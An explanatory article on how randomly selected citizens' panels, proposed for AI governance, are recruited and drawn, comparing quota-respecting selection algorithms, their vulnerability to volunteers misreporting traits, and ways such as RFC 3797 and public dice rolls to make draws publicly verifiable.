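# Random selection of citizen panels on AI policy: does an auditable procedure make them more credible?

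## What is a randomly selected citizens' panel, and what would make one credible?

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lot instead of by election or appointment. Trial juries are a familiar example. Since the 1980s governments have increasingly used sortition to set up mini-publics, which are groups of citizens, selected at least partly at random, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, usually of about 50 to 200 people, that meets over several days or weekends. Smaller ones have names such as citizens' jury, panel or council, which vary by country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, had 733 such processes in its database by October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, a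 non-profit institute that promotes assemblies.

The convener is the body that commissions a panel and sets its question. It is most often a public authority, and in nearly all cases the panel only advises it. That advice can still matter a good deal, as in an Irish example that Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives in Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. In 2016 the Irish parliament convened 99 randomly chosen people to consider the constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended legalisation, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

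People have recently started calling for such panels on AI. In five national polls from 2026, collected by Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But polls give only a broad idea of which rules people would support, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. Companies that stand to lose money from the resulting rules would have a motive to dispute who was eligible, who was invited and who ran the draw.

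People have long been suspicious of those who run draws, and the idea of holding draws in public is also old. Athens in the fifth century BCE filled most of its public offices by lot, from citizens who volunteered. The Athenians later chose juries with a machine called the kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots in ten columns, one for each tribe. Would-be jurors handed in bronze tokens, which went into the slots for their tribe. A magistrate poured marbles of two colours through a funnel, where they lined up in random order, and then released them one at a time. One colour put a whole row of ten men on the jury, and the other sent the row home. Bystanders could follow the result, and every jury had equal numbers from each tribe. Women and enslaved people had no tokens, and a fair draw could not correct their exclusion.

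### From the population to the panel

Serving on a citizens' panel is voluntary, and most people invited decline. Organisers therefore often select in two stages, inviting a large number of people at random and then drawing the panel from those who accept. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who analysed 282 processes from 1986 to 2019 for the OECD, found two-stage selection in 59% of them. In another 22%, organisers recruited in a single stage, usually by hiring a polling company to find people who matched a demographic profile.

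Selection starts with the sampling frame, the list or method organisers use to invite people. It may be a population register, an electoral roll, a file of postal addresses or a set of randomly dialled phone numbers. Anyone missing from the frame has no chance of a seat. Electoral rolls exclude residents without citizenship, for example, and postal files exclude people without a fixed address. Voter lists are often a poor choice on their own for this reason, according to *Before the Assembly*, the chapter on preparation in DemocracyNext's handbook. Address lists can also make the chances unequal. If each letter goes to a household and only one person there may reply, someone who lives alone has a better chance of being selected than someone who lives with five other adults.

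The choice of frame also determines who counts as the public. In 2017 Yarra Valley Water, a public water authority in Australia, recruited a jury of 35 from its own customers to consider its five-year plan. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that the organisers emailed 240,000 customers and, to reach people with little or no internet access, posted letters to 5,000 addresses. A water supplier's customers are more or less the same people its plans affect. An AI company that recruited from its own users would miss everyone who is affected by its products but does not use them.

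The number of invitations depends on the size of the population and how many people the organisers expect to refuse. A small town may need only 2,000, while national panels often need 20,000 or more. The German parliament planned to send about 20,000 letters to fill 160 seats, according to the Bundestag's *Random sampling*. The organisers of France's climate convention contacted 250,000 people, according to an explainer by Democracy Technologies.

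Eligible volunteers form the pool, which is small. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, learned from practitioners that typically 2% to 5% of those contacted are willing to take part; Democracy Technologies cites estimates of about 7% for invitations by letter. The rate varies with the topic, the time required and who signs the invitation (a minister's or mayor's signature helps). Payment seems to bring in more young people and people on low incomes, though Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė could not test this on their own cases because they had no response rates by group.

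A low response rate would do little harm if the people who said yes were like the people who said no. They are not, and this is the problem of self-selection: the pool overrepresents the kinds of people who are more inclined to accept. Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, shows how large the effect can be. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households and got 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. Of the volunteers, Procaccia reports, 63% were in the top category of education, against 27% of the British public. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that one person read each letter and that the letters reached both groups in proportion to their numbers:

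| | Top education category | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Letters received | 8,100 | 21,900 |
| Volunteers | 1,088 | 639 |
| Share who volunteered | 13.4% | 2.9% |
| Seats in a plain lottery among volunteers | 69 | 41 |
| Seats in proportion to the population | 30 | 80 |
| Average chance of a seat for a volunteer, if seats are proportional | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Average chance of a seat for someone who got a letter, if seats are proportional | 0.37% | 0.37% |

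A fair lottery among the volunteers would have more than doubled the weight of highly educated people. To prevent this, organisers set quotas, which require a certain number or range of panel members with a given characteristic. In an example from *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. The usual categories are age, gender, place of residence and some measure of income or education. Climate Assembly UK used seven categories, including how worried people were about climate change, because climate sceptics rarely volunteer for a panel on reaching zero emissions.

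Volunteers report these characteristics themselves when they register. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) study how much a false answer can raise someone's chance of a seat. After registration, a selection algorithm looks for groups of volunteers that satisfy all the quotas, and a random draw decides which people become the panel.

The group is rarely complete and balanced after the first draw, according to *Citizens’ Participation Using Sortition*, a practical guide for organisers. People fall ill, change jobs or lose interest. Some organisers keep a reserve list, while others go back to the pool. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of stand-ins as a separate selection problem. This choice matters because an organiser who fills empty seats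 by hand brings back the discretion that the lottery was meant to remove, at a time when few outsiders are still watching.

### Why choose by lot

Advocates of sortition give three reasons for it, and the reasons lean on different parts of the process.

One is equality, meaning that everybody should have the same chance to serve. If a panel of *k* people came straight from a population of *n*, and nobody refused, each person's chance would be *k*/*n*. In practice, equality depends most on the first stage, which needs a complete frame and truly random invitations. Quotas make equal chances impossible within the pool of volunteers. In the table, volunteers outside the top education category have more than four times the chance of the others. But as the last row shows, people sent a letter have the same average chance in both groups, because the quota cancels out the difference in their willingness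 to volunteer.

So it matters which group is supposed to have equal chances. In their 2020 paper, Flanigan and colleagues sought equal chances across the whole population, which requires estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation. *Fair algorithms* sought chances as equal as the quotas allow among the volunteers, which requires no such estimate. Neither approach can include people who would never accept an invitation.

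The second aim is resemblance, which political theorists call descriptive representation. The panel should be a small copy of the public, so that its conclusions approximate what the public would think after the same hearings and discussions. In a plain lottery with no refusals, giving everyone an equal chance also produces resemblance, since a group that makes up a tenth of the population gets, on average, a tenth of the seats. When people select themselves by accepting or declining, resemblance depends instead on the quotas in the second stage, and extends only to the characteristics somebody thought to list. Practitioners differ on which aim should come first when the two conflict. Gerwin, Szuca and colleagues, in *Designing the Process of Random Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, would put demographic accuracy first.

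The last reason is that random selection resists capture. When a public body issues an open call, stakeholders and advocacy groups tend to dominate. The OECD lists independence from interest groups and from wealthy people and organisations among the reasons panels work, and attributes that independence to the lottery. For example, if organisers send letters to 30,000 randomly chosen households in a country of 30 million, a lobby with 1,000 committed supporters, each in a separate household, can expect its supporters to receive about one letter in total. This protection requires both the invitations and the final draw to be random, because an organiser who can quietly choose people at either stage can pack the panel.

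Random selection does not prevent bias in the decisions people make before and after the draw. Democracy Technologies raises the concern that whoever picks the quota categories could choose them to tilt the outcome. DemocracyNext sensibly advises conveners to hand the work to a separate organisation and appoint an independent oversight group, but the public must then trust whoever appoints the overseers. Lobbyists can also approach panel members once they are selected. Procaccia responds that people who will never stand for re-election are free to vote their conscience. This is plausible for party pressure, but less clearly true of money or a one-sided set of expert witnesses.

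### What "credible" can mean

People who call a panel credible may mean that the random selection followed its announced rules, that the panel resembles the public, or that its advice deserves weight. A panel can meet any one of these standards and fail another.

A plain lottery among the British climate volunteers could have been honest, and filmed to prove it, and still have produced a panel dominated by the highly educated. A polling company that rings people until every quota is full can deliver a group that matches the census on every listed characteristic, but outsiders cannot tell whether the people called were chosen by chance or for convenience. Baharav and Flanigan's definition of transparency requires that the public be able to confirm that the selection is random and that the organisers are not secretly stacking the panel. This covers the honesty of the draw but not the other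 two matters.

Whether a panel's advice deserves weight depends on much that happens after selection, including how much time members had, what evidence they heard, who chose the experts and how the convener framed the question. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė assess the design of a process separately from the quality of its deliberation and its influence on policy. The kind of question also matters. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are very well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear for those values. It would be odd to defer to the same panel as much on why a particular safety test failed.

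Having many participants is not enough to earn that weight either. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore suggests starting with a consultation through AI companies' own chatbots, some of which have around a billion users. She concedes that the resulting document would have limited legitimacy because the group, though large, might not be representative.

Perceived legitimacy is how far people outside the panel accept it, or a decision based on its advice, as rightful, and researchers measure it with surveys. Whether a panel deserves that acceptance is a separate question, which has to be judged from how it was selected and run. People may trust a rigged panel because they don't know it was rigged, or dismiss an honest one because they dislike its conclusions. The literature often conflates the two questions. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, for example, define "design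 integrity" as the procedures that make the public perceive a process as fair and also keep it in line with good practice, as if the same procedures would reliably do both. They also write that people trust random draws because cheating is very difficult, but they cite a practitioners' handbook for this, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Climate Assembly UK had a quota on opinion and France's climate convention did not. Such a quota can make a panel's views on its topic more like the public's, and so arguably make the panel more deserving of trust. But people may trust it less, because an organiser who sorts volunteers by their views can look like someone arranging the result. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report this as a serious argument for leaving opinions out of the selection.

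## How does an algorithm pick a representative panel from unrepresentative volunteers?

Once registration closes, the organisers need a rule for drawing a panel that meets their quotas from the pool of volunteers. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) gives the standard mathematical form of the problem. The volunteers are numbered from 1 to *n*, and the panel has *k* members. For each group *g* with a quota, such as women or people under 30, the organisers set a minimum and a maximum number of seats. A valid panel is any set of *k* volunteers that keeps within these limits for every group.

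The algorithm gives each valid panel *P* a probability λ(*P*), with the probabilities adding up to 1, and then draws one panel using those probabilities. A volunteer's selection probability is the sum of λ(*P*) over all the valid panels that include that person. Since every panel has *k* members, the selection probabilities of the *n* volunteers always add up to *k* and average *k*/*n*. The choice of algorithm can only change how this total is divided among the volunteers.

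Suppose that ten people volunteer, eight graduates and two non-graduates, and that a panel of four must have two of each. Both non-graduates must then serve, along with two of the eight graduates, so there are 28 possible panels. If the algorithm treats the graduates alike, each has a 25% chance of being chosen. No algorithm can meet the quota and also give all ten volunteers the same 40% chance.

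If the quotas cover only one characteristic, organisers can draw the required number at random from each group. Real panels usually have quotas for several characteristics, and the groups overlap, so choosing a young woman from the north fills a seat under three quotas. Treating every combination as a separate group is impractical, because six characteristics with four values each make 4,096 combinations, far more than there are seats. Even deciding whether any panel can meet all the quotas is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but real pools are usually small enough for a computer to handle.

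### Picking people one at a time

Older selection programs were greedy: they built the panel one person at a time, making whatever choice looked best at that step. In their 2021 paper, Flanigan and colleagues describe the version that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had used before it switched to the authors' own method. Before each pick, the program calculates a score for every group:

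need = (minimum quota − members already picked) ÷ (members still in the pool)

The program takes the group with the greatest need and picks one of its remaining members at random. When a group reaches its maximum, the program removes the rest of that group from the pool. If it gets stuck or finishes with a quota unmet, it starts again.

This works well in the ten-volunteer case. The non-graduates have a need of 2/2 and the graduates 2/8, so the program picks both non-graduates and then two graduates at random. But when quotas overlap, it can leave some volunteers with very little chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues construct a pool of 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman, for a panel of 200 with at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. Drawing 100 women and 100 men at random would always meet these quotas and give everybody a 10%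 chance. Under the greedy program, however, liberals have the greatest need, then men, then liberals again, so it alternates between liberal women and conservative men for the first 198 picks. The conservative woman can only get one of the last two seats, and her chance is at most 0.2%. The program contains no explicit rule against conservative women, and someone reading it would not easily notice that it disadvantages them.

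### Raising the lowest chance first

The algorithm in the 2021 paper instead works out the fairest set of selection probabilities before drawing a panel. Its definition of "fairest" is leximin, a rule that raises the lowest selection probability as far as the quotas allow, then raises the next lowest as far as possible without undoing the first step, and so on.

Their supplement has an example with three seats and five volunteers, three young and two old. The panel must have two young people and one old person, including at least one woman and one man. Any two of the young volunteers can serve with either of the old ones, except in the one combination that is all women, so there are five valid panels.

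| Volunteer | Chance under the greedy method | Chance under leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (young woman) | 58% | 67% |
| Ciara (young woman) | 58% | 67% |
| Dan (young man) | 83% | 67% |
| Bob (old man) | 67% | 50% |
| Ella (old woman) | 33% | 50% |

(The supplement gives Dan's chance under the greedy method as one half, but the panel probabilities it lists add up to five sixths.) Every panel includes exactly one of Bob and Ella, so their chances add up to 100% and the lower of the two cannot exceed 50%. Leximin gives each of them 50%, then gives three people equal chances at the two young seats.

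A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the fairest probabilities for drawing each one. It then searches for the panel that would improve fairness the most, adds it, and repeats. When no other panel would improve fairness, the result is provably the fairest possible. This usually takes few rounds, because a fairest distribution never needs more panels than there are volunteers.

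Flanigan and colleagues compared the two methods on data from ten assemblies, run by six organisations in Europe and North America, with pools of 70 to 1,727 people and panels of 20 to 170. They ran the greedy program 10,000 times on each pool to estimate each volunteer's chance of selection. In nine of the ten pools, at least one volunteer had a chance close to zero. Under leximin, the lowest chance in each pool was between 26% and 65% of the average, *k*/*n*, with a median of 49%. The largest pool came from a national British panel with the same numbers of volunteers and seats as Climate Assembly UK. The average chance there was 6.4%, and the unluckiest volunteer had a 2.6% chance under leximin and at most 0.03% under the greedy method. Leximin took 67 minutes on a laptop for this pool and no more than seven for any of the others.

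Leximin improved the chances of many volunteers. In the median assembly, 46% of the pool had a lower chance of selection under the greedy method than the lowest chance leximin gave anyone. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all chances are equal, was 5 to 16 percentage points lower under leximin in the nine assemblies where the greedy method did badly.

The greedy method gives some volunteers such low chances of selection that they can't be offset by how readily those kinds of people volunteer. In the median case, the unluckiest volunteer's chance was less than a hundredth of the average. To make up for that, people like that volunteer would have to volunteer more than 100 times as readily as the average person. This is impossible when the average response rate is 2% to 5%, because their response rate would have to exceed 100%.

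### Gaming the quotas with false answers

Volunteers supply their own information, and some answers, such as opinions, are impossible to check. Suppose one of the eight graduates in the ten-volunteer case poses as a non-graduate. Three people then compete for the two non-graduate seats, so each has about a 67% chance of selection. That is up from 25% for the impostor and down from 100% for the honest non-graduates. The panel still appears to meet every quota, but it will have an average of 1.33 real non-graduates instead of 2.

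Any algorithm that treats people with the same answers alike produces these numbers. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* with a climate panel of ten. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned about climate change and 4 are less concerned, while the quotas reserve eight seats for the first group and two for the second. A more concerned volunteer who claims to be less concerned raises their chance of selection from 8% to 40%. Volunteers need no inside knowledge to do this, because anybody can guess which group will be underrepresented.

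A larger pool reduces the gain from lying. With 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates competing for the same four seats, a graduate who lied would raise their chance of selection from 2.5% to 9.5%. That is still nearly a fourfold increase, but the gain is 7 percentage points instead of 42.

The fairness goal starts to matter when quotas overlap, and leximin then has a serious weakness. In an example adapted from the proof in the 2024 paper, a panel of ten must have five graduates and five non-graduates, and also five people who are worried about climate change and five who are not. The pool has 800 worried graduates, 100 unworried graduates and 100 worried non-graduates, but no unworried non-graduates. Each worried graduate on the panel would need an unworried non-graduate to balance both quotas. There are none, so the 800 worried graduates have no chance of being selected.

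Now suppose one of the 800 worried graduates falsely claims to be an unworried non-graduate. A panel with the impostor has room for exactly one worried graduate, so the other 799 can only get a seat on panels that include the impostor. Leximin raises the lowest chances first and doesn't limit the highest, so it places the impostor on every panel, which raises this person's chance of selection from 0% to 100%.

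Researchers have proposed two other goals that restrain high chances. Minimax makes the highest selection probability as low as possible. Goldilocks, from Baharav and Flanigan, penalises chances that are too high or too low, by minimising

(highest chance) ÷ (*k*/*n*) + (*k*/*n*) ÷ (lowest chance)

Working through the invented case under each rule, first with a pool one tenth the size and then with the full 1,000, gives these results:

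| Rule | Impostor's chance, 100 volunteers | Impostor's chance, 1,000 volunteers | Chance of each honest worried graduate, 1,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 100% | 0.125% |
| Goldilocks | 89% | 28% | 0.035% |
| Minimax | 45% | 5% | 0.006% |

The rules that restrain the impostor also take chances away from the honest people who depend on the impostor's presence.

Flanigan and colleagues proved in 2024 that this weakness of leximin does not go away in larger pools. However many people volunteer, there are pools in which one liar can become certain of a seat. The same is true of Nash welfare, a goal that maximises the product of everyone's chances. Under minimax, by contrast, the most that anyone can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, provided that the pool has plenty of people of the types needed to fill a panel. No rule can do better than that rate. (The proofs concern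 a slightly relaxed problem, in which a panel may miss a quota by a few seats.)

They also tested the rules on eight real pools, which they enlarged by copying them. Leximin and Nash welfare stayed easy to manipulate as the pools grew, even when a volunteer lied simply by giving the most underrepresented answer to every question. Minimax became harder to manipulate, but it was very unfair to some volunteers, since in each of the eight pools it gave at least one of them no chance of being selected.

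Goldilocks is a compromise. Baharav and Flanigan consider *c* people who lie together in a pool of *n* volunteers. They assume that every combination of characteristics is common and that everybody could serve on some valid panel if all answers were honest. Under Goldilocks, no liar can then gain more than an amount proportional to √*c*/*n*, whereas under leximin the gain can be proportional to *c*/*n*. If one volunteer in twenty lies, the Goldilocks bound shrinks as the pool grows, but leximin's does not. However, Goldilocks guarantees each volunteer only a chance proportional to 1/(*n*√*c*). Baharav and Flanigan prove that some such sacrifice is unavoidable, because any rule that guarantees everyone a chance of at least *z* can, in the worst case, let a liar gain an amount proportional to *cz*. The Goldilocks guarantee does not cover the invented pool, where 800 people could not serve on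 any valid panel if everyone answered honestly.

The compromise works better on real data than the theory would suggest. In seven of nine pools, Goldilocks came within 10% of both the highest achievable minimum chance of selection and the lowest achievable maximum. In the worst of the nine, its minimum chance was 70% of the best possible, and its maximum was 1.38 times the lowest achievable, compared with 3.5 times for leximin. Goldilocks looks like the better default for a convener who expects some dishonesty.

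But in four of the nine pools, the quotas guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat under every rule, as in the ten-volunteer case. Only a larger pool or looser quotas can fix that. Practitioners told Baharav and Flanigan that volunteers who lie mostly seem to act alone, and tend to claim membership of marginalised groups when the claim is hard to challenge. This evidence is anecdotal, and it comes from panels that few organised interests had much reason to infiltrate.

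### Making the draw as random as possible

Different sets of possible panels can give everyone the same selection probabilities. In the ten-volunteer case, an organiser could sort the eight graduates into four fixed pairs and draw one pair. Each graduate would still have a 25% chance, but only 4 of the 28 valid panels could be drawn. The leximin software limits the possible panels in a similar way on a larger scale, since it stops once it has enough panels to produce the right probabilities.

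de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose maximising the entropy of the draw instead. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and its formula is −Σ λ(*P*) log λ(*P*), summed over all valid panels. It is zero when one panel is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the draw with four fixed pairs has an entropy of 2 bits, and an equal chance for all 28 panels gives 4.8 bits. So if the quotas are the only constraint, maximising entropy simply means giving every valid panel the same chance.

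This is easy to explain to a layperson. Organisers draw *k* volunteers at random, check the group against the quotas, and draw a new group if it fails. In the ten-volunteer case, 28 of the 210 possible groups of four pass, so this would take 7.5 draws on average, but in a real pool it would take far too long. The paper's algorithm gives the same odds by counting valid panels. It goes through the volunteers in order and, given the seats already filled, counts the valid panels that include the next person and those that don't. It includes that person with a probability equal to the first number's share of the total. If there are too many quotas to count with, it leaves some out, checks them after the draw, and redraws if the panel fails them.

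The algorithm managed to draw a panel in 78 of 86 real lotteries, most of them from organisers in Britain, Canada and Australia. The eight failures all had at least eight characteristics with quotas, and most were large panels. For 47 lotteries the authors could compare the fairness of four methods:

| | Maximum entropy | Greedy | Leximin | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance in the pool (median lottery) | 0.8% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
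| Lowest chance in the pool (average) | 3.4% | 2.1% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Highest chance in the pool (average) | 91% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| Gini coefficient (average) | 0.478 | 0.505 | 0.441 | 0.443 |

Maximum entropy is fairer than the greedy method but clearly less fair than leximin or Goldilocks. In the five-volunteer example, Ella is on two of the five valid panels, while Dan is on four. Maximum entropy gives Ella a 40% chance because it doesn't compensate her for fitting on fewer panels.

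Maximum entropy's advantage is variety within the panel. In 39 lotteries, de Azevedo and Gölz counted how many different combinations of characteristics each panel contained. On a normalised scale, maximum entropy scored 0.914 and leximin 0.823. They also built a hybrid that aims for leximin's selection probabilities but otherwise makes the draw as random as possible. It scored 0.910, so leximin's lower variety seems to come from the small number of panels its software chooses among, not from its fairness goal. However, the hybrid is slow. It produced results for only 48 of the 86 lotteries, and in some of those it stopped before reaching the target probabilities.

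Maximum entropy provably achieves the optimal rate of protection against manipulation, under assumptions equivalent to those of the 2024 paper. A liar's possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the pool size *n* grows, and everyone who fits on a valid panel has some chance of selection. However, the rate leaves out a very large constant. For a panel of *k* people, the bound on anyone's chance is *k*/(κ^*k* × *n*), where κ is roughly the share of the pool taken up by each of the types needed to fill a panel. If κ is one tenth and the panel has ten members, the bound is uninformative until the pool exceeds 100 billion people. In the invented climate pool, the impostor would have a 98% chance with 100 volunteers, 68% with 1,000 and 17% with 10,000. Goldilocks does better at all three sizes. The tests on real lotteries do not measure manipulation, so how much protection maximum entropy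 gives at ordinary pool sizes remains open.

Maximum entropy also helps transparency in one way, because the quotas alone determine the distribution. Organisers and programmers have nothing further to adjust, and they can describe the rule in a sentence. But maximum entropy is harder to combine with a uniform lottery, in which organisers publish a numbered list of panels and draw one number in public. Baharav and Flanigan found that a list of 1,000 panels reproduced the Goldilocks probabilities almost exactly. With maximum entropy, organisers have to fill the list with randomly sampled panels, so the published chances are less precise. For a pool of 1,000 people and a list of 10,000 panels, there is at least a 99% probability that nobody's chance is off by more than 2.5 percentage points. The typical error is much smaller, about 0.2 points for somebody with a 4% chance.

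### Traits that have no quota

De Azevedo and Gölz tested how well panels represent traits that have no quotas. They removed one characteristic at a time from the quotas of real lotteries and calculated how often the panel would have met the missing quota anyway. Maximum entropy met it more often than the standard versions of leximin and Goldilocks, which had no chance of meeting it for many of the missing characteristics. Panels can also misrepresent combinations of traits. For the national British panel, Flanigan and colleagues found that both leximin and the greedy method missed the correct share of some two-characteristic groups by more than 15 percentage points.

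So the choice of algorithm makes some difference to traits without quotas, but it only rearranges the volunteers and cannot add the views of people who refused. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes volunteer pools as usually highly self-selected on ideology as well as demographics. Organisers can set a quota for an opinion if they think of it in advance and know how common it is in the population. Which traits matter is itself a research question. For *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), researchers showed more than 1,700 people in Britain pairs of imaginary assembly members and asked which would represent them better. The descriptions included party affiliation and concern about climate change as well as the usual demographics.

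When a trait has no quota, it is hard to measure how far volunteers differ from the population on it, because people who ignore the invitation provide no data. Suppose that half of all non-graduates distrust the government, and that they are a fifth as likely to volunteer as the other half. Then only one in six non-graduate volunteers will be distrustful. If distrust is unrelated to the other quotas, the same will be true, on average, of the non-graduates on the panel. This can happen even when the panel has the right number of non-graduates and the draw is fair. Sending more invitations would bring in more volunteers, but with the same imbalance.

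## How can outsiders check that a draw was honest?

Every selection algorithm relies on the organiser to run it once and accept the result. An organiser who dislikes the panel can secretly rerun the algorithm until it produces one they prefer. Nobody could detect this from the final panel alone, because it would meet the quotas and could have come from a single honest draw.

Suppose the organiser wants something that has a 5% chance in an honest draw, such as a seat for a particular volunteer. Each draw has a 95% chance of failing to deliver it, and 20 independent draws all fail with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The organiser therefore succeeds at least once with probability

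1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

An outcome with a 1% chance on each draw has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in about 230 draws. When de Azevedo and Gölz tested their algorithm on a pool of 312 people and a panel of 35, it needed 70 seconds of preparation and then 0.014 seconds to draw each panel. At that speed, 230 draws would take about three seconds after the preparation.

For outsiders to be able to check a draw, the organiser has to settle every choice in advance and then take the random numbers from an outside source. Publishing the program is not enough. If it picks fresh random numbers every time it runs, an outsider who runs it will get a different panel from the announced one even if the organiser was honest.

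### Settling everything before the random number arrives

The order of the steps matters:

1. The organiser publishes the quotas, the selection program and the rule for replacing people who drop out.
2. The organiser fixes the list of volunteers, including its order.
3. The organiser names a public source of random numbers and a future time at which to read it.
4. When the time comes, the organiser feeds that number, called the seed, into the program.
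5. The organiser publishes the seed, and others rerun the program to see whether they get the same panel.

The IETF and US election officials, described below, can publish their lists. An organiser who has to keep the list private can publish a cryptographic hash of the file before the draw and show the file itself to an auditor afterwards. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. If the auditor computes the same hash, the file has not changed since the hash was published.

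A hash alone does not hide short or guessable contents. Someone who suspects that a file contains only one particular name can hash that name and compare the results. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this, as with the "masking value" in *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020). The organiser must also publish the hash in one prominent place. Otherwise, they could post hashes of several different lists and later point to whichever suited them. A matching hash shows only that the list stayed the same after the hash was published, so this check would not detect a list full of the organiser's friends.

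The program uses a pseudorandom number generator to expand the seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so others can repeat the draw. They also need the same versions of any software the program relies on, because a different version can produce a different panel from the same seed.

### How the IETF draws its nominating committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has published a method of this kind, RFC 3797. The IETF draws the ten voting members of its nominating committee, which proposes people for the organisation's leadership, from a pool of about 100 volunteers. In some earlier years, a member of the clergy or the chair's spouse picked the names from a container. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, explains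 that a checkable draw protects the administrator from suspicion as much as it protects the organisation from a dishonest administrator.

The administrator publishes a numbered list of eligible volunteers and allows time for disputes about who belongs on it. The administrator also names the sources of randomness in advance, such as particular future drawings of public lotteries. Eastlake works through an example with 25 made-up volunteers and three made-up sources: a daily lottery number, the winning horses at a racetrack and the six numbers of a second lottery. The program joins the results into one string:

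9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./

It adds a counter to the string, hashes it and treats the hash as a very large number. Dividing this number by 25 leaves a remainder of 16, and adding one gives 17, so the 17th person on the list, Lee, gets the first place. The program then increases the counter, hashes again, and divides by 24 to choose among the remaining 24 people. (The 2004 method uses a hash function called MD5. Researchers have since learned to make pairs of files with the same MD5 hash, so it is no longer safe for commitments.)

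The list must not change once the lottery results are known. If the administrator removed the last of the 25 names, the program would divide the first hash by 24. The remainder would be 17, so the first place would go to the 18th person, Longsuffering, instead of Lee. An administrator who could rule on five doubtful cases after seeing the results could choose from 32 possible lists, which is almost as good as choosing from 32 secret draws. That would give the administrator about an 81% chance of getting an outcome that has a 5% chance in a single draw.

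Eastlake's solution is to leave people whose eligibility is in doubt on the list and never renumber it. If the program picks someone who turns out to be ineligible or who declines, the administrator takes the next pick in the same ordered sequence. Volunteers who complain after the deadline that they are missing from the list are automatically refused. Everyone has about a week after the draw to repeat the calculation.

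Stock prices have proved a poor source of randomness because trading suspensions, share splits and changes in how exchanges report figures leave the administrator to decide which number counts. Eastlake recommends using only three or four sources, because each extra one could be late or cancelled. The last source to arrive should contribute a lot of randomness by itself. Otherwise, someone with slight influence over it could work out the result of each possible value and push for the one they liked.

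The IETF has an easier task than the organisers of a citizens' panel. Its volunteers agree to have their names published, and it has no demographic quotas, so a few lines of arithmetic are enough to pick the members.

### Dice, sealed envelopes and beacons

US election officials face a similar problem when they check vote counts. In a risk-limiting audit, people examine a random sample of paper ballots by hand to see whether the machine count gave the right winner. A cheat who knew in advance which ballots were in the sample could leave those alone and falsify the rest.

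Colorado held the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017. The secretary of state opened it with two hats, one holding the names of people in the room and the other holding ten-sided dice, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Colorado’s First-In-The-Nation Audit Takes The Next Step Toward More Secure Elections* (2017). For the 2024 presidential primary, officials first chose which contests to audit, then rolled 20 dice at a public meeting to produce the seed 49879697059735635258. They published the seed with a link to the audit software's source code, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2024 Presidential Primary Election* (2024). Pennsylvania also rolls 20 dice, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice* (2023). In Orange County, California, members of the public roll some of the dice, and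 the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* directs observers to a separate program that can reproduce the sample.

Twenty dice give 10^20 possible seeds, or about 66 bits of randomness. That is more than enough for an IETF draw of ten people from 100, which has about 2^44 possible outcomes. Choosing 110 people from 1,727 would need nearly 600 bits for every possible group to have a chance, before the quotas rule some out. The shortfall hardly matters in practice, because Eastlake calculates that 40 bits already bring each person's chance of selection very close to its correct value.

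An official can rig a dice roll even while people watch. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, 2008) lists ways to do it. The official could swap loaded dice in and out, put something sticky on one side of a die, or practise a controlled throw. Inspecting the dice afterwards proves little, since they may not be the ones the official rolled.

In one proposal, election officials, candidates, party officials and concerned citizens each roll five dice ten times at home. They each write down their 50 digits, seal them in a signed envelope and put it in a transparent locked box. Officials later open all the envelopes in public, and a computer combines the digits into a seed. Anyone can copy the sheets and redo the calculation on their own computer.

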